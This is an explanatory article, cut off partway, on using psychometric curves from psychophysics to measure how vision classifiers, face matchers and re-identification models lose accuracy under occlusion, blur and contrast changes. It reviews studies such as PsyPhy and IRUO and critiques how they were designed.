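# Psychometric curves for machine vision: plotting recognition accuracy against occlusion, blur and contrast

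## What a psychometric curve is and why it is used on machines

A psychometric curve plots how often an observer answers correctly against the strength of a stimulus, such as a patch of stripes, a tone or a photograph. It comes from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people's responses relate to physical stimuli. Psychologists have worked on such measurements since the mid-nineteenth century.

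Computer vision researchers adopted the method, replacing the observer with a program. The program may be a classifier, which names the object in an image; a face matcher, which decides whether two photographs show the same person; or an object detector, which locates objects and draws a box around each. The researchers make the images harder with a perturbation, a controlled change such as covering part of the object, blurring the picture or altering its contrast. The horizontal axis shows the perturbation level, the number that sets the strength of the change. In a sweep, researchers test the same images at a series of levels between a lower and an upper bound, and plot the accuracy at each level as a point on the curve.

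### A human experiment

Foley and Legge (1981), in *Contrast Detection and Near-Threshold Discrimination in Human Vision*, measured how much contrast a person needs to see a faint pattern. The pattern was a grating, a square patch of vertical light and dark stripes on an evenly grey screen, and its contrast was how far the stripes departed from that grey. Each trial had two intervals, marked by tones, each a tenth of a second long and 0.6 seconds apart. The grating appeared in a randomly chosen interval, and the screen stayed blank in the other. The observer then pressed one of two keys to indicate which interval had held the grating. An observer who had seen nothing had to guess, and would be right on half of such trials.

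Foley and Legge first ran a quick search for the contrast at which the observer answered correctly 75% of the time. They then chose eight contrasts, ranging from a quarter of that value to one and a half times it, and presented them in random order. One curve took 1,800 trials, roughly 200 for each contrast, or about three hours at their pace. The share of correct answers rose with contrast in an S shape. It stayed near 50% where the stripes were too faint to help, climbed steeply, and levelled off as errors became rare.

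In a further run, Foley, who was one of the two observers, compared a few contrasts with a blank screen about 300 times each. With stripes of medium width, he chose the right interval on 59.6% of trials at a contrast of 0.153%, 76.0% at 0.230% and 88.4% at 0.307%. The grating didn't switch from invisible to visible at any one contrast. His accuracy rose from a little better than guessing to almost 90% as the contrast doubled, so anyone who wants a single limit of vision has to choose an accuracy level to define it.

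### The psychometric function

The psychometric function is the equation that researchers fit to such points. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, give its general form for a stimulus that becomes easier to see as it grows stronger, so that the curve rises. A perturbation makes the task harder as it grows stronger. The same function then falls:

p(s) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)·S(s)

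Here s is the perturbation level and p(s) is the probability of a correct answer. S(s) is a smooth function that falls from 1, where the perturbation does no harm, to 0, where it has removed everything useful from the image. S is usually a standard S-shaped function, such as the logistic or the Weibull, turned upside down. The chance level γ is the accuracy of guessing, and the curve cannot settle below it unless the observer is systematically wrong. The lapse rate λ is the error rate that remains even when the image is easy, so the curve starts at 1 − λ. Foley and Legge fitted a rising version with γ at one half and no lapses, in which the percentage correct at contrast C was 100 − 50·exp(−aCᵇ), where a reflects the observer's sensitivity and b the steepness. In all six of their detection curves, b was close to 3.

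Lapses in people are moments of inattention. For example, an observer might blink, miss the stimulus and guess wrong. Wichmann and Hill keep λ below 0.06 when they fit a curve, because they think an observer who lapses more often needs to be encouraged or replaced. *Psychophysical measurements in children* (Witton, Talcott and Henning, 2017) reports that the rate rarely approaches 5% among trained adults, but that schoolchildren aged seven to twelve got 19% of deliberately easy trials wrong in a hearing test. For a classifier, λ is the share of unperturbed images it gets wrong, which can exceed 6%.

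The two constants change the accuracy at the midpoint of the curve. A classifier that chooses among sixteen categories and errs on 2% of clean images has γ = 1/16 = 0.0625 and λ = 0.02. Its accuracy falls from 98% to 6.25%, a drop of 91.75 percentage points. Halfway down, where S = 0.5, accuracy is 0.0625 + 0.9175 × 0.5 = 0.521, or 52% rather than 50%. With the same lapse rate, midpoint accuracy is 74% for two choices and 49% for a thousand.

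The difference is small between tasks with sixteen and a thousand choices, but large between either of those and a two-choice task. At 60% accuracy, S has dropped to 0.21 in the two-choice task, most of the way to guessing, but only to 0.59 in the sixteen-choice task. Raw accuracies from tasks with different numbers of choices therefore do not belong on the same vertical axis without a correction for chance.

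Most reports summarize a curve by its threshold and slope. The threshold is the perturbation level at which accuracy crosses a stated value. Prins and Kingdom (2018), in *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research*, note that this value usually lies halfway between the upper and lower limits of the curve, which for two choices and no lapses is the 75% that Foley and Legge used. Since the value is a convention, a threshold means little without the accuracy it refers to. The slope is how steeply accuracy falls around the threshold. Two classifiers may both reach their midpoint when 40% of the object is hidden, while one is nearly perfect up to 35% and useless by 45%, and the other loses accuracy from the first covered patch.

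### Forced choice, and where to place the levels

Foley and Legge used a forced-choice task, in which the observer must pick one of a fixed set of answers. This fixes γ in advance at one divided by the number of alternatives, provided that guesses favour none of them. In a yes/no task, where the observer sees a single stimulus and reports whether the grating was there, γ depends on the observer's willingness to say yes. Two people with equally good eyes will therefore produce different curves if one answers "yes" when in doubt and the other answers "no".

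A classifier with a fixed list of labels makes a forced choice by design. *PsyPhy* (RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer, 2016), a framework for running psychophysical tests on vision models, treats a network trained on 1,000 categories of labelled photographs from ImageNet as an observer with 1,000 alternatives. An object detector fits this scheme poorly because it may report no boxes or twenty.

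The experimenter also has to choose which levels to test. In the method of constant stimuli, the experimenter fixes the levels beforehand and divides the trials among them, as Foley and Legge did with their eight contrasts. In adaptive testing, the observer's answers determine the next level. Under a common rule that Witton and colleagues describe, the stimulus becomes about 11% weaker after two correct answers in a row and stronger by the same factor after every error. The level then hovers around the point where the observer is right 70.7% of the time, and the average of the levels at which it reverses direction serves as the threshold.

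Adaptive testing is meant to save trials. Witton and colleagues estimate that a full human curve may take more than 100 trials at each of at least five well-placed levels, too many for a restless child. But an adaptive run concentrates its trials around one point, so Kuss et al. (2005) advise against using it to estimate the whole curve. The usual argument for adaptive testing has little force with machines, because a program does not tire and another thousand images take only more computing time. RichardWebster and colleagues use fixed levels throughout.

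### The name "item-response curve"

RichardWebster and colleagues call their plots item-response curves, a term they take from a textbook on item response theory. Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues (2018), in *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics*, write that item response theory lets an experimenter map each condition to an accuracy. This is a loose use of the theory and can mislead a reader who knows it.

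Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational testing. Each pupil has an unobserved ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b. In one common version, the probability of a right answer is c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))), where c allows for guessing and a is how sharply the question separates weaker pupils from stronger ones. The tester estimates abilities and difficulties together from a table of the pupils' answers. The formula looks much like a psychometric function, with c in place of γ. But it gives accuracy as a function of ability, which the tester infers from the answers, whereas a vision paper plots accuracy against a physical quantity that the experimenter sets.

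RichardWebster and colleagues count correct answers at each perturbation level and join the points, without estimating abilities or difficulties. They describe each point as reflecting an individual stimulus, but their procedure computes it as the accuracy over one image from every class. The same average can therefore include an image that a network fails to recognise at the slightest blur and another that it recognises at every blur level. "Psychometric curve" is the safer name for such a plot.

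### From benchmark scores to curves

Vision models are usually graded on a large fixed collection of images, with the result reported as a single figure, such as the percentage labelled correctly. The images typically come from the web and differ in lighting, distance, focus and clutter, and nobody has recorded the amounts. RichardWebster and colleagues point out that when a classifier gets one wrong, there is no straightforward way to tell which condition was responsible. In a sweep, the experimenter changes one condition by known amounts and leaves the rest of the image alone, so a fall in accuracy can be traced to a particular level of that condition.

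Invented figures for two sixteen-way classifiers, tested on the same objects with more and more of each object hidden, make the difference concrete.

| Share of object hidden | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A, accuracy | 98% | 96% | 90% | 20% | 6% | 62% |
| Classifier B, accuracy | 98% | 80% | 62% | 44% | 26% | 62% |

A benchmark with equal parts of the five conditions would rank the two equally. But A is a much better choice for a camera when objects are up to 40% hidden, and is nearly useless where 60% is common. The average doesn't show this difference, and a benchmark with a different mix of conditions could have put either one ahead.

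Real sweeps have found failures of this kind. RichardWebster and colleagues tested five image-recognition networks on computer-rendered objects in a two-choice matching task, where guessing gives 50%. When they shrank the object to a fifth of its original size, its structure was still clearly visible, but accuracy fell to about 60% or lower for every network, a drop that a pooled score would hide. The networks date from around 2014, so the figure can't be used to judge present systems.

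The curve shows the conditions under which recognition fails, but the cause inside the network has to be inferred. The same paper reports that blur greatly reduced accuracy in the matching task, and attributes this to each unit in the network responding to only a limited patch of the image. That may be right, but the curve would have looked the same if the cause were something else, such as training photographs that contained little blur.

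Sünderhauf and colleagues, writing about robots, argue that claims that a model has reached human level should be based on human behaviour across varying conditions. They point to face detection, where people and models had both reached the dataset's ceiling, but the curves showed a clear gap between them. They still consider datasets necessary for training and useful for a first screening of models.

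The method came to computer vision from two lines of research, which RichardWebster and colleagues trace in their survey of earlier work. One began with engineers who wanted to know why their systems failed. In 2012, Hoiem and colleagues proposed breaking down the errors of object detectors by occlusion, size, viewpoint and similar properties. In 2016, Wilber and colleagues systematically applied noise, blur, occlusion and compression to photographs to see when face detection failed. The other line came from the study of human vision. Riesenhuber and Poggio compared people with a model of the visual cortex on rendered shapes in 2000. In 2014, Scheirer and colleagues used people's accuracy and reaction times to measure how hard each training image was, and trained a better face detector with the results. PsyPhy combined the two lines by running the psychologist's procedure on the networks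 themselves, comparing models with one another over millions of images. Geirhos and colleagues followed in 2017 with a comparison of people and networks on degraded images.

A person may give different answers to the same image on two trials, which is one reason Foley and Legge needed about 200 trials at each contrast. Most vision models give the same answer every time, so a machine's curve falls gradually because the images differ, and its slope means something different from the slope of a human curve.

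## Building a curve for a classifier or a face matcher

Repeating trials adds nothing with most vision models, so a tester who wants a smooth curve needs more images. The PsyPhy framework, by RichardWebster and colleagues, takes one image from every class a network can name and makes it harder to recognise in 200 steps. The same group later adapted the method to face matching, and a Harvard student applied it to recognising pedestrians.

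### The starting image and its perturbations

The tester begins with a pool of images for each class. For photographs, RichardWebster and colleagues used the ImageNet training set, about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. They also rendered 40 three-dimensional models of objects from ImageNet classes, each 100,000 times at random angles and sizes.

PsyPhy then selects one image per class, called the network's preferred view. A classifier produces a number for each of its 1,000 labels. The numbers add up to one, and the label with the largest number is the network's answer. PsyPhy uses this largest number as the image's score, making it negative if the answer is wrong. A photograph of a teapot therefore scores 0.97 if the network labels it "teapot" at 0.97, and −0.80 if the network labels it "bucket" at 0.80. The preferred view is the image with the highest score in the pool, though several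 images often tie. With rendered objects, the search finds only an approximate winner, because an object can be turned and resized in endless ways.

The idea comes from research on people. Blanz and colleagues showed in 1999 that people favour certain views of an object, called canonical views. Psychologists can start near such a view and expect every observer to get the easiest trials right. Nobody knows in advance which view suits a network, so PsyPhy has to search for it.

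The next step is to perturb the preferred view at 200 log-spaced levels, each the same multiple of the one before. Five log-spaced levels from 0.1 to 10, for example, would be 0.1, 0.32, 1, 3.2 and 10, with three of the five in the lowest tenth of the range. This spacing gives detail while the image is nearly intact but leaves wide gaps at the strongest perturbations, which is a drawback if a network fails only there.

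RichardWebster and colleagues altered the photographs in six ways: blur, occlusion, random black and white specks, and changes in brightness, contrast and sharpness. Each preferred view yielded 201 images, including the original. With 1,000 classes and five networks, that made about a million images per condition and about nine million in total, which fits nine conditions if increases and decreases in brightness, contrast and sharpness are counted separately.

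### Two ways of deciding right or wrong

In one of PsyPhy's two tasks, the network chooses among its 1,000 labels, and its answer is right if the correct label gets the highest score. Accuracy at each level is the share of classes it gets right, and guessing would give 0.1%. Each class contributes one image, so each point on the curve for photographs is based on 1,000 answers. Each point for rendered objects is based on only 40, so one object can change the accuracy at that point by 2.5 percentage points.

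The other task copies a standard experiment called match-to-sample, in which a person sees a sample and then picks the better match from two alternatives. Here the sample is the perturbed image, and the alternatives are the same image before the perturbation and the preferred view of a different class, chosen at random. The program runs all three images through the network and records the activations in the final feature layer, the list of numbers from which the network computes its label. It then calculates Pearson's correlation, a measure of how closely two lists rise and fall together, between the sample and each alternative. The answer is right if the sample correlates more strongly with its own original, as when a blurred teapot correlates at 0.62 with the sharp teapot and at 0.55 with a bicycle.

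This matching task is easier than it sounds because the correct alternative is the picture from which the program made the sample. With no perturbation, the two pictures produce identical activations, so their correlation is exactly 1. The curve must therefore start at 100%, even for an untrained network with random weights. A network could also find the right match by the background. A photograph of a teapot on a red tablecloth may still resemble its original after heavy blur because both pictures are mostly red. High accuracy on this task shows that the activations have changed little enough to tell one picture from another, but not that the network can recognise a teapot.

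The 1,000-label task is closer to what the networks learned to do, but its score depends only on the label, not the activations. RichardWebster and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between a task's fidelity and its difficulty.

### Results for networks of 2012 to 2014

The five networks were AlexNet, CaffeNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. All are convolutional networks, which analyse an image by sliding small filters across it, and all were trained on the same ImageNet photographs.

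RichardWebster and colleagues had expected the networks to do fairly well in the matching task. Accuracy was stable when the researchers rotated the rendered objects or changed the contrast or sharpness, but it fell below 80% under the other perturbations, including blurring and shrinking the objects.

Accuracy was much lower with 1,000 labels than in the matching task. One of the rotations caused only moderate dips in matching but pushed some networks below 20% at certain angles when there were 1,000 labels. Part of this gap comes from the different chance levels, since a network that is a fifth of the way from guessing to perfection scores 60% with two choices and 20% with a thousand. The rest may arise because the matching task is more lenient, as a rotated chair has to resemble only its own earlier picture.

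Raising the contrast of the photographs quickly reduced accuracy in the 1,000-label task, but lowering it barely affected accuracy until the objects had very little contrast left. The paper infers from this that such networks should work well for driving in the dark.

The five networks produced similar curves. VGG-19 has three more layers than VGG-16 but was no more robust. AlexNet and CaffeNet are nearly identical but perform two operations in opposite orders, and neither had an advantage. RichardWebster and colleagues conclude that the training data influence a network's behaviour more than its design does, but the experiment can't establish this because it never varied the training data. The networks also shared much of their design, which could equally well explain the similar curves. A proper test would train one design on several sets of photographs and compare the curves.

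The paper also tests how far a curve shifts when the network changes slightly, by switching off a random half of the units in two late layers of AlexNet, using five different random choices. The curves kept roughly the same shape, which the paper treats as a good sign. But in over half of the cases, the largest gap between two runs exceeded 10 percentage points, and the biggest was 16.5. Because curves can shift this much within a single network, a gap of a few points between two networks is weak evidence that one design is more robust.

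### Newer networks

Later studies have tested newer networks on perturbed images, but those closest to PsyPhy change its procedure in important ways. *Psychophysical-Score* (RichardWebster, Dulay and colleagues, 2022) tested twelve models, including ResNet and several designs inspired by the brain. It blended pairs of objects in several proportions and asked which blends looked most alike, so its results don't show the point at which recognition fails.

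*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) comes closer to a sweep, covering 14 kinds of image corruption over a continuous range, from the original image to one with no visible information. The models include convolutional networks and vision transformers, a newer design that splits an image into patches and compares them with one another. The study reports weaknesses that existing benchmarks had missed, which supports PsyPhy's main argument with more recent models.

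In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) used the 1,000-label task to test older and newer networks, including VGG, GoogLeNet, ResNet, ConvNeXt and three kinds of transformer. They covered each object with horizontal bars that were black, a colour from the object or a colour from the surrounding scene. The older kinds of convolutional network did worst with black bars, while most transformers did worst with colours from the scene. ResNet-101, a convolutional network, labelled 18 of the 80 photographs correctly under every condition, and a vision transformer labelled 71 correctly under every condition.

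Such a large difference between two designs makes it risky to apply PsyPhy's results to transformers. But King and colleagues used a single amount of occlusion, which gives only one point on a curve. From that point alone, we can't tell whether ResNet-101 would have failed with much thinner bars or only just failed with these.

### Adapting the procedure to faces

A face matcher converts each photograph into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are, instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. To identify somebody, it compares a new photograph, called the probe, with a gallery of stored ones. It reports a match if the similarity reaches a fixed value called the match threshold, which is different from the threshold of a psychometric curve.

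Richard Webster, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Psychophysics for Making Face Recognition Algorithms More Explainable*, adapted PsyPhy to face matching. They removed every person whom the matcher already confused with somebody else or failed to recognise, instead of searching for the best picture of each class. They call this step herding, after an older classification of people as animals. It keeps only the sheep, who are easy to match to themselves and hard to confuse with others. It removes goats, who are hard to match, lambs, who are easy to impersonate, and wolves, who are good at impersonating others.

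The program compares the faces at a trial match threshold and draws a link between any two people whom the matcher confuses. It removes the person with the most links, counts again, and continues until no links remain. Suppose the matcher confuses Ann with both Beth and Carol. Removing Ann eliminates both links, whereas removing Beth would leave the one between Ann and Carol. The program repeats this process for 250 match thresholds and picks the one that removes the fewest people. If several tie, it picks the highest to avoid false matches, even at the risk of missing true ones.

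The match threshold then stays fixed. The program perturbs each remaining face, compares it with the unperturbed set, and calculates the share of faces that still match their originals.

Richard Webster and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection on which the best matchers had reached nearly perfect scores. They applied nine kinds of perturbation, including blur, occlusion, contrast and several sorts of noise, each at 200 log-spaced levels. The five matchers were three deep networks (VGG-Face, FaceNet and OpenFace), a small three-layer network, and OpenBR, a program that relies on hand-designed features. The test required about 13.7 billion comparisons.

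Surprisingly, four of the five matchers kept all 1,000 faces as sheep, including the small network chosen by searching through random weights. This is probably because the herding algorithm, as printed, compares the set of photographs with itself, although the accompanying text describes a split into probes and gallery. Any photograph matches itself perfectly, so a matcher tested this way will recognise everybody, and it can avoid every false match if the match threshold is high enough.

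If the experiment ran as printed, the rule for breaking ties matters, because many match thresholds would remove nobody and the program would look for the highest of them. Only a near-copy of a photograph would pass at that threshold, so a slight blur could count as a failure even if the matcher would still have ranked the right person first among the thousand. An observer's caution has a similar effect in a yes/no task. The thresholds can't have been impossibly strict for every matcher, since some perturbations had no effect on VGG-Face. Still, it would be safer to set the threshold on different photographs of the same people, at the same rate of false matches for every matcher.

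### FaceNet against OpenFace

The most useful result of the face study concerns two programs that should have behaved alike, since both were other developers' versions of FaceNet, a method published by Google. Richard Webster and colleagues tested one version also called FaceNet and another called OpenFace. On the LFW benchmark, FaceNet had a reported accuracy of 0.992 and OpenFace 0.9292. FaceNet therefore made about one error for every nine by OpenFace, and anyone choosing by the benchmark would have picked FaceNet.

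The curves reversed the order, with FaceNet doing much worse than OpenFace across the experiments. In most of them, FaceNet failed well before the other matchers. The gap also appeared with computer-generated faces whose expressions changed in 50 steps. Both matchers had trouble with several expressions, but FaceNet had more. Closing the eyes was enough to sharply reduce the match rates of FaceNet, OpenFace and OpenBR, but did not affect VGG-Face or the small network.

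After seeing the curves, Richard Webster and colleagues went through the code and the training data, and found three differences:

| | OpenFace | FaceNet (the version tested) |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 500,000 from two collections | Part of a larger collection, without difficult images such as partly covered faces and silhouettes |
| Network design | The one in Google's paper | A different one, Inception ResNet v1 |
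| Finding and aligning the face | dlib, a software library | A separate neural network |

The paper suggests that the training photographs are the most likely cause, because a network that has seen few partly covered faces has had little chance to learn to recognize them. This is plausible and fits the researchers' earlier view that training data matter more than design. But all three differences occur together, so the curves can't separate their effects. Retraining FaceNet with the difficult photographs put back would test the explanation directly.

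Richard Webster and colleagues conclude that people should avoid this version of FaceNet. That goes too far for anyone whose photographs resemble those in LFW, where it made far fewer errors. The advice suits a camera that often captures blurred or partly covered faces better, though even there it depends on how strict each program's match threshold was. The comparison is more convincing as evidence that engineers can use a curve to decide where to look for a weakness.

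OpenBR's results were also unexpected. It beat several of the deep networks in most experiments, although many programs easily outperform it on ordinary benchmarks. The authors credit its hand-designed features, which describe local texture and edges. The match thresholds could again have contributed, especially since OpenBR was the only matcher that didn't keep all 1,000 faces.

### Pedestrians seen by different cameras

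*Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models* (Nicholson, 2020), an undergraduate thesis, applied the method to person re-identification, the task of recognising the same pedestrian in pictures taken by different cameras or at different times. This helps a self-driving car keep track of people who disappear behind a van. The model ranks a gallery of pictures by their similarity to a query picture, and its answer is right if the top picture shows the same person. There is no match threshold, so this is a true forced choice.

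Nicholson perturbed only the queries and used the ordinary test sets without removing difficult people, so the curves start at very different accuracies. OSNet, one of the best models, was right 94.3% of the time on Market-1501, a set of pictures from fixed cameras, and 46.7% of the time on a set Nicholson made with cameras on a moving car. Each time, the model had been trained on the same kind of pictures it was tested on.

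Black occlusion rising from the feet reduced accuracy most. Cropping the picture and stretching the remainder back to full size reduced it less, and shifting the picture reduced it least. Nicholson then ran further sweeps to find out why occlusion was so harmful. One possibility was that the models had never seen large black areas in training. When he filled the covered area by repeating the last visible row of pixels instead, accuracy held up much better. Another possibility was that covering a person from below removes the shoes completely and then the trousers, whereas covering from the side leaves half of each. Accuracy also held up better when he covered from the side. These results are consistent with both explanations, which a single curve could not have tested.

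The curves also showed that, although AlignedReID was designed to cope with badly aligned pictures, it lost accuracy faster under cropping than a standard ResNet-50 with one extra layer did on two of the three test sets. On the third, the pictures from the car, OSNet began as the most accurate of these three models but fell behind the other two when the crop reached somewhere between 10% and 20% of the picture.

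### Which images should the curve start from?

The choice of starting images affects the whole curve. PsyPhy starts from the photographs that each network scores highest, while Nicholson starts from whatever the test set contains.

Selection is meant to isolate one cause of failure. An ordinary photograph may already be dim or badly framed, so an error after a little blur may not be due to the blur alone. RichardWebster and colleagues therefore want the network's response to be at its maximum before they change anything, so that a perturbation can only weaken it or leave it unchanged. In the face study, Richard Webster and colleagues similarly remove people who already cause errors, because those errors would obscure the effect of the perturbation.

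A curve that starts from such images begins near 100% almost by definition. Selecting them sets the psychometric function's lapse rate λ close to zero, whatever the network's error rate on ordinary photographs. Because accuracy starts at its maximum, it can only fall, so the useful information is how far the perturbation can go before that happens.

Testing only each class's preferred view, the photograph the network labels with the most confidence, also changes the curve. Suppose every class has five photographs. The network gets one wrong with nothing covered, and starts to get the other four wrong when 15%, 30%, 45% and 60% of the object is covered. Accuracy over all the photographs is 80% with nothing covered, 60% when a fifth of the object is covered and 40% when two fifths are. If the preferred view is the most resistant of the five, accuracy on preferred views alone stays at 100% until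 60% of the object is covered, then drops to zero. The same network's curve now starts higher, falls later and is much steeper. Real preferred views won't always be the most resistant photographs, particularly when many tie for the top score, but a photograph that a network labels with great confidence can probably be covered more than an average one before the network gets it wrong.

PsyPhy adds to this advantage by using photographs from the training set, which the networks had already been trained to classify correctly. RichardWebster and colleagues did this on purpose, to bias each network towards "expert" performance. This strengthens their negative results, because a network that fails on a blurred copy of its best training photograph will probably do no better on a new one. But it also makes their positive results weaker evidence. The steady accuracy at low contrast, for instance,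 was measured on the 1,000 photographs that were easiest for each network, and accuracy may be lower on new photographs.

PsyPhy's comparison between networks also mixes differences in the networks with differences in the photographs, because each network has its own set of preferred views. AlexNet's best picture of a dog might be a close-up of the head, while VGG-16's might show a whole dog on a lawn. The same blur removes more detail from the smaller dog, so VGG-16 could end up with the lower curve even if it handles blur better on any given picture. The face study mostly avoids this problem because four of its five matchers used the same 1,000 photographs.

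A shared test set removes the problem. King and colleagues gave all their networks the same 80 photographs, taken from ImageNet's validation set so that none had appeared in training. They still chose the photographs by hand, looking for isolated, in-focus objects that filled about half the picture. Nicholson used unselected test queries to be closer to real conditions. Current software leaves the choice of images to the tester. NRTK, an open-source toolkit from the company Kitware, produces these curves for any images, model and scoring rule the user supplies, according to its *Interfaces* documentation page.

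Using unselected images also has a drawback, because models then start from different accuracies and their drops in accuracy are harder to compare. Nicholson measured robustness by the perturbation level at which a model falls to half its starting accuracy. By this measure, a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet appeared very robust, although it performed poorly throughout. A model that falls from 10% to 5% has lost the same fraction of its accuracy as one that falls from 94% to 47%, but the first model is of little use at either level. Nicholson advises reading the measure together with the starting accuracy.

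A shared, unselected test set is better for predicting how a system will perform in use, because users will also encounter its errors on clean images. To study the effect of blur alone, a tester can keep only the test photographs that every model recognises when they are unperturbed, so that all the curves start at 100% and refer to the same pictures. The weakest model's errors largely determine which photographs this filter removes, so the tester should also report the number removed.

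## Choosing and measuring the axis: occlusion, blur and contrast

Even with well-chosen photographs, a curve can mislead if its horizontal axis poorly measures how much harder the images have become to recognize. "40% occluded" may mean that 40% of the picture is covered or that 40% of the object in it is, and a blur that makes a distant pedestrian unrecognizable may barely affect a near one.

### How much of the object is hidden

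Testers usually give occlusion as the percentage of either the picture or the object that is covered. The share of the picture is easy to set because it depends only on the size of the bar drawn over it. But if the object fills a quarter of the picture, a bar over 20% of the picture could cover only background or hide 80% of the object, and both images would be plotted at the same point on the axis.

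To measure how much of an object is hidden, the tester needs a mask, which is a map of the object's pixels. The hidden share is the number of mask pixels under the occluder divided by the total number in the mask. This works well for pasted occluders, since the whole object was visible beforehand. If the object was already partly hidden in the photograph, someone has to guess where the rest of it is.

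The percentage hidden also doesn't capture which parts are missing. Covering 30% of a cat could hide its head or part of its back. With Nicholson's pedestrians, covering them from the side harmed recognition less than covering them from the feet up. Placing occluders at random gives a curve for a typical position, but if the tester always starts from the same edge, the curve applies only to that edge.

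The colour of the occluder also matters. *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact on object recognition* (2026) reports that King and colleagues' black bars reduced the accuracy of older convolutional networks more than the coloured bars did, although both hid about a quarter of the object.

### The IRUO study

Most occlusion tests paste shapes over the image. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset called Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO) to test how classifiers cope when real objects block the view. Its images come from OVIS, a collection of videos in which each object was already labelled as not hidden, up to 50% hidden, or more than 50% hidden.

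The researchers cropped the objects out of the video frames and kept 23 classes, which gave them 61,400 training images and 26,400 test images. No object appeared in both sets. Three occlusion levels make a coarse axis, because an object that is 5% hidden is plotted at the same point as one that is 45% hidden. The test set is also less varied than 26,400 unrelated images would be, because neighbouring video frames look much alike.

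Kassaw and colleagues tested fourteen versions of seven networks. VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50 are convolutional, while ViT-B, DeiT-B and Swin-B are transformers. The seventh, CompositionalNet, is a convolutional network designed to separate the parts of an object from whatever covers them. Some versions were trained with extra techniques, such as Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another. Each version was trained on ImageNet and then on IRUO images of unoccluded objects.

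To allow a comparison with people, the researchers drew a subset of 552 images, eight for each class at each level. They left out small and blurred images so that occlusion would be the main difficulty. Twenty people labelled 200 images each, so about seven people saw each image. They chose the class through a series of menus, from broad groups to narrow ones, so nobody had to remember all 23 names. The researchers then excluded the two people who did consistently worse than others on the same images.

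| Accuracy on the human test subset | Nothing hidden | Up to 50% hidden | More than 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompositionalNet | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 79.9% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| ViT-B | 67.4% | 66.3% | 61.4% |
| DeiT-B | 84.2% | 78.3% | 72.3% |
| Swin-B | 91.8% | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Swin-B with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
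| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |

Swin-B with Mixup was the best model at every level. It trailed people by 0.7 percentage points with nothing hidden, 2.5 points with up to half hidden and 2.8 points with more than half hidden. Each level has only 184 images, so any one accuracy is uncertain by about three points, and the human lead could be partly luck. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers merged similar classes such as bird, parrot and poultry, so confusion between similar classes does not appear to explain it.

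CompositionalNet, which was designed to handle occlusion, did worst on occluded images. Kassaw and colleagues suggest that IRUO is too varied for the model, since its earlier success was on a dataset of vehicles.

On the full test set, all fourteen versions lost between 29 and 35 points of accuracy from the easiest level to the hardest. The researchers take this to mean that no model has a special advantage under occlusion, and that better accuracy on whole objects brings better accuracy on occluded ones. This fits the points lost, but the models kept different fractions of their initial accuracy, from 48% for CompositionalNet to 67% for Swin-B with Mixup.

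The measured effect of occlusion also differs between the two test sets. Swin-B with Mixup lost 29.7 points on the full set but only 16.8 on the human subset, and ResNet-50 lost 32.5 and 17.4. The most likely reason is that heavily hidden objects in the videos are often small or blurred as well, and the researchers had filtered such images out of the subset. The subset also gives every class equal weight, which may account for some of the difference. Either way, objects more than 50% hidden in real footage are also harder to recognize for other reasons, so the drop in the full-set curve can't be attributed to occlusion alone.

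### Pasted shapes and real objects

Kassaw and colleagues also pasted five kinds of occluder onto the unoccluded IRUO images: white, black, noisy and zebra-striped boxes, and objects cut from other photographs. The results below are for images with more than half of the object hidden.

| Model | Real occluder | White box | Black box | Noise box | Zebra box | Pasted object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
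| Swin-B with Mixup | 59.7% | 75.8% | 78.9% | 79.3% | 75.4% | 73.1% |
| DeiT-B | 57.4% | 72.8% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 35.9% | 73.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 46.8% | 50.3% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% |
| ViT-B | 47.7% | 31.7% | 25.8% | 36.6% | 15.6% | 35.4% |

The strongest models usually handled pasted shapes much better than real occluders. DeiT-B scored 86.2% with or without black boxes hiding up to half of the object, but 72.9% when real occluders hid up to half. Part of the gap may come from the small and blurred objects in real footage. The average hidden share could also differ between the two sets of images, even though both fall between 0% and 50%.

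The researchers also tested whether models rank in the same order under pasted occluders as under real ones. They used the Friedman test, which checks whether several rankings agree more than random orderings would. The agreement was far too strong to be chance, so they concluded that pasted occlusion is a reasonable substitute for real occlusion when comparing models.

This conclusion holds for large differences between models, but two rankings can agree well beyond chance and still differ on the model a buyer cares about. ViT-B ranked eighth of fourteen models with real occluders that hid up to half the object, and last with all five kinds of pasted occluder. With more than half the object hidden, ResNet-50 beat DeiT-B when the occluders were zebra boxes but trailed it by more than ten points when they were real objects. A curve made with pasted bars can therefore suggest which model is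 better, but a model may fail at a different hidden share behind a real hedge or a parked car.

### Solid and diffuse occluders

A fence and a wall can hide the same share of a dog, but the dog shows through the gaps in the fence. Kassaw and colleagues call an occluder diffuse when it is thin or broken up in this way. To measure diffuseness, they take the proportion of each occluding pixel's neighbours that are not occluding, then average it over all occluding pixels. The proportion is 0 for a pixel deep inside a solid box and 1 for an isolated pixel.

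One experiment used solid grey boxes, upright lines and grids, or slanted lines and grids to hide up to 90% of each object. Five new volunteers labelled 50 images each. At high levels of occlusion, Swin-B did about as well as people when the objects were behind solid boxes, but fell further behind people when the occluders were lines or grids. At the highest level, the gap between Swin-B and people varied by about nine points depending on the type of occluder.

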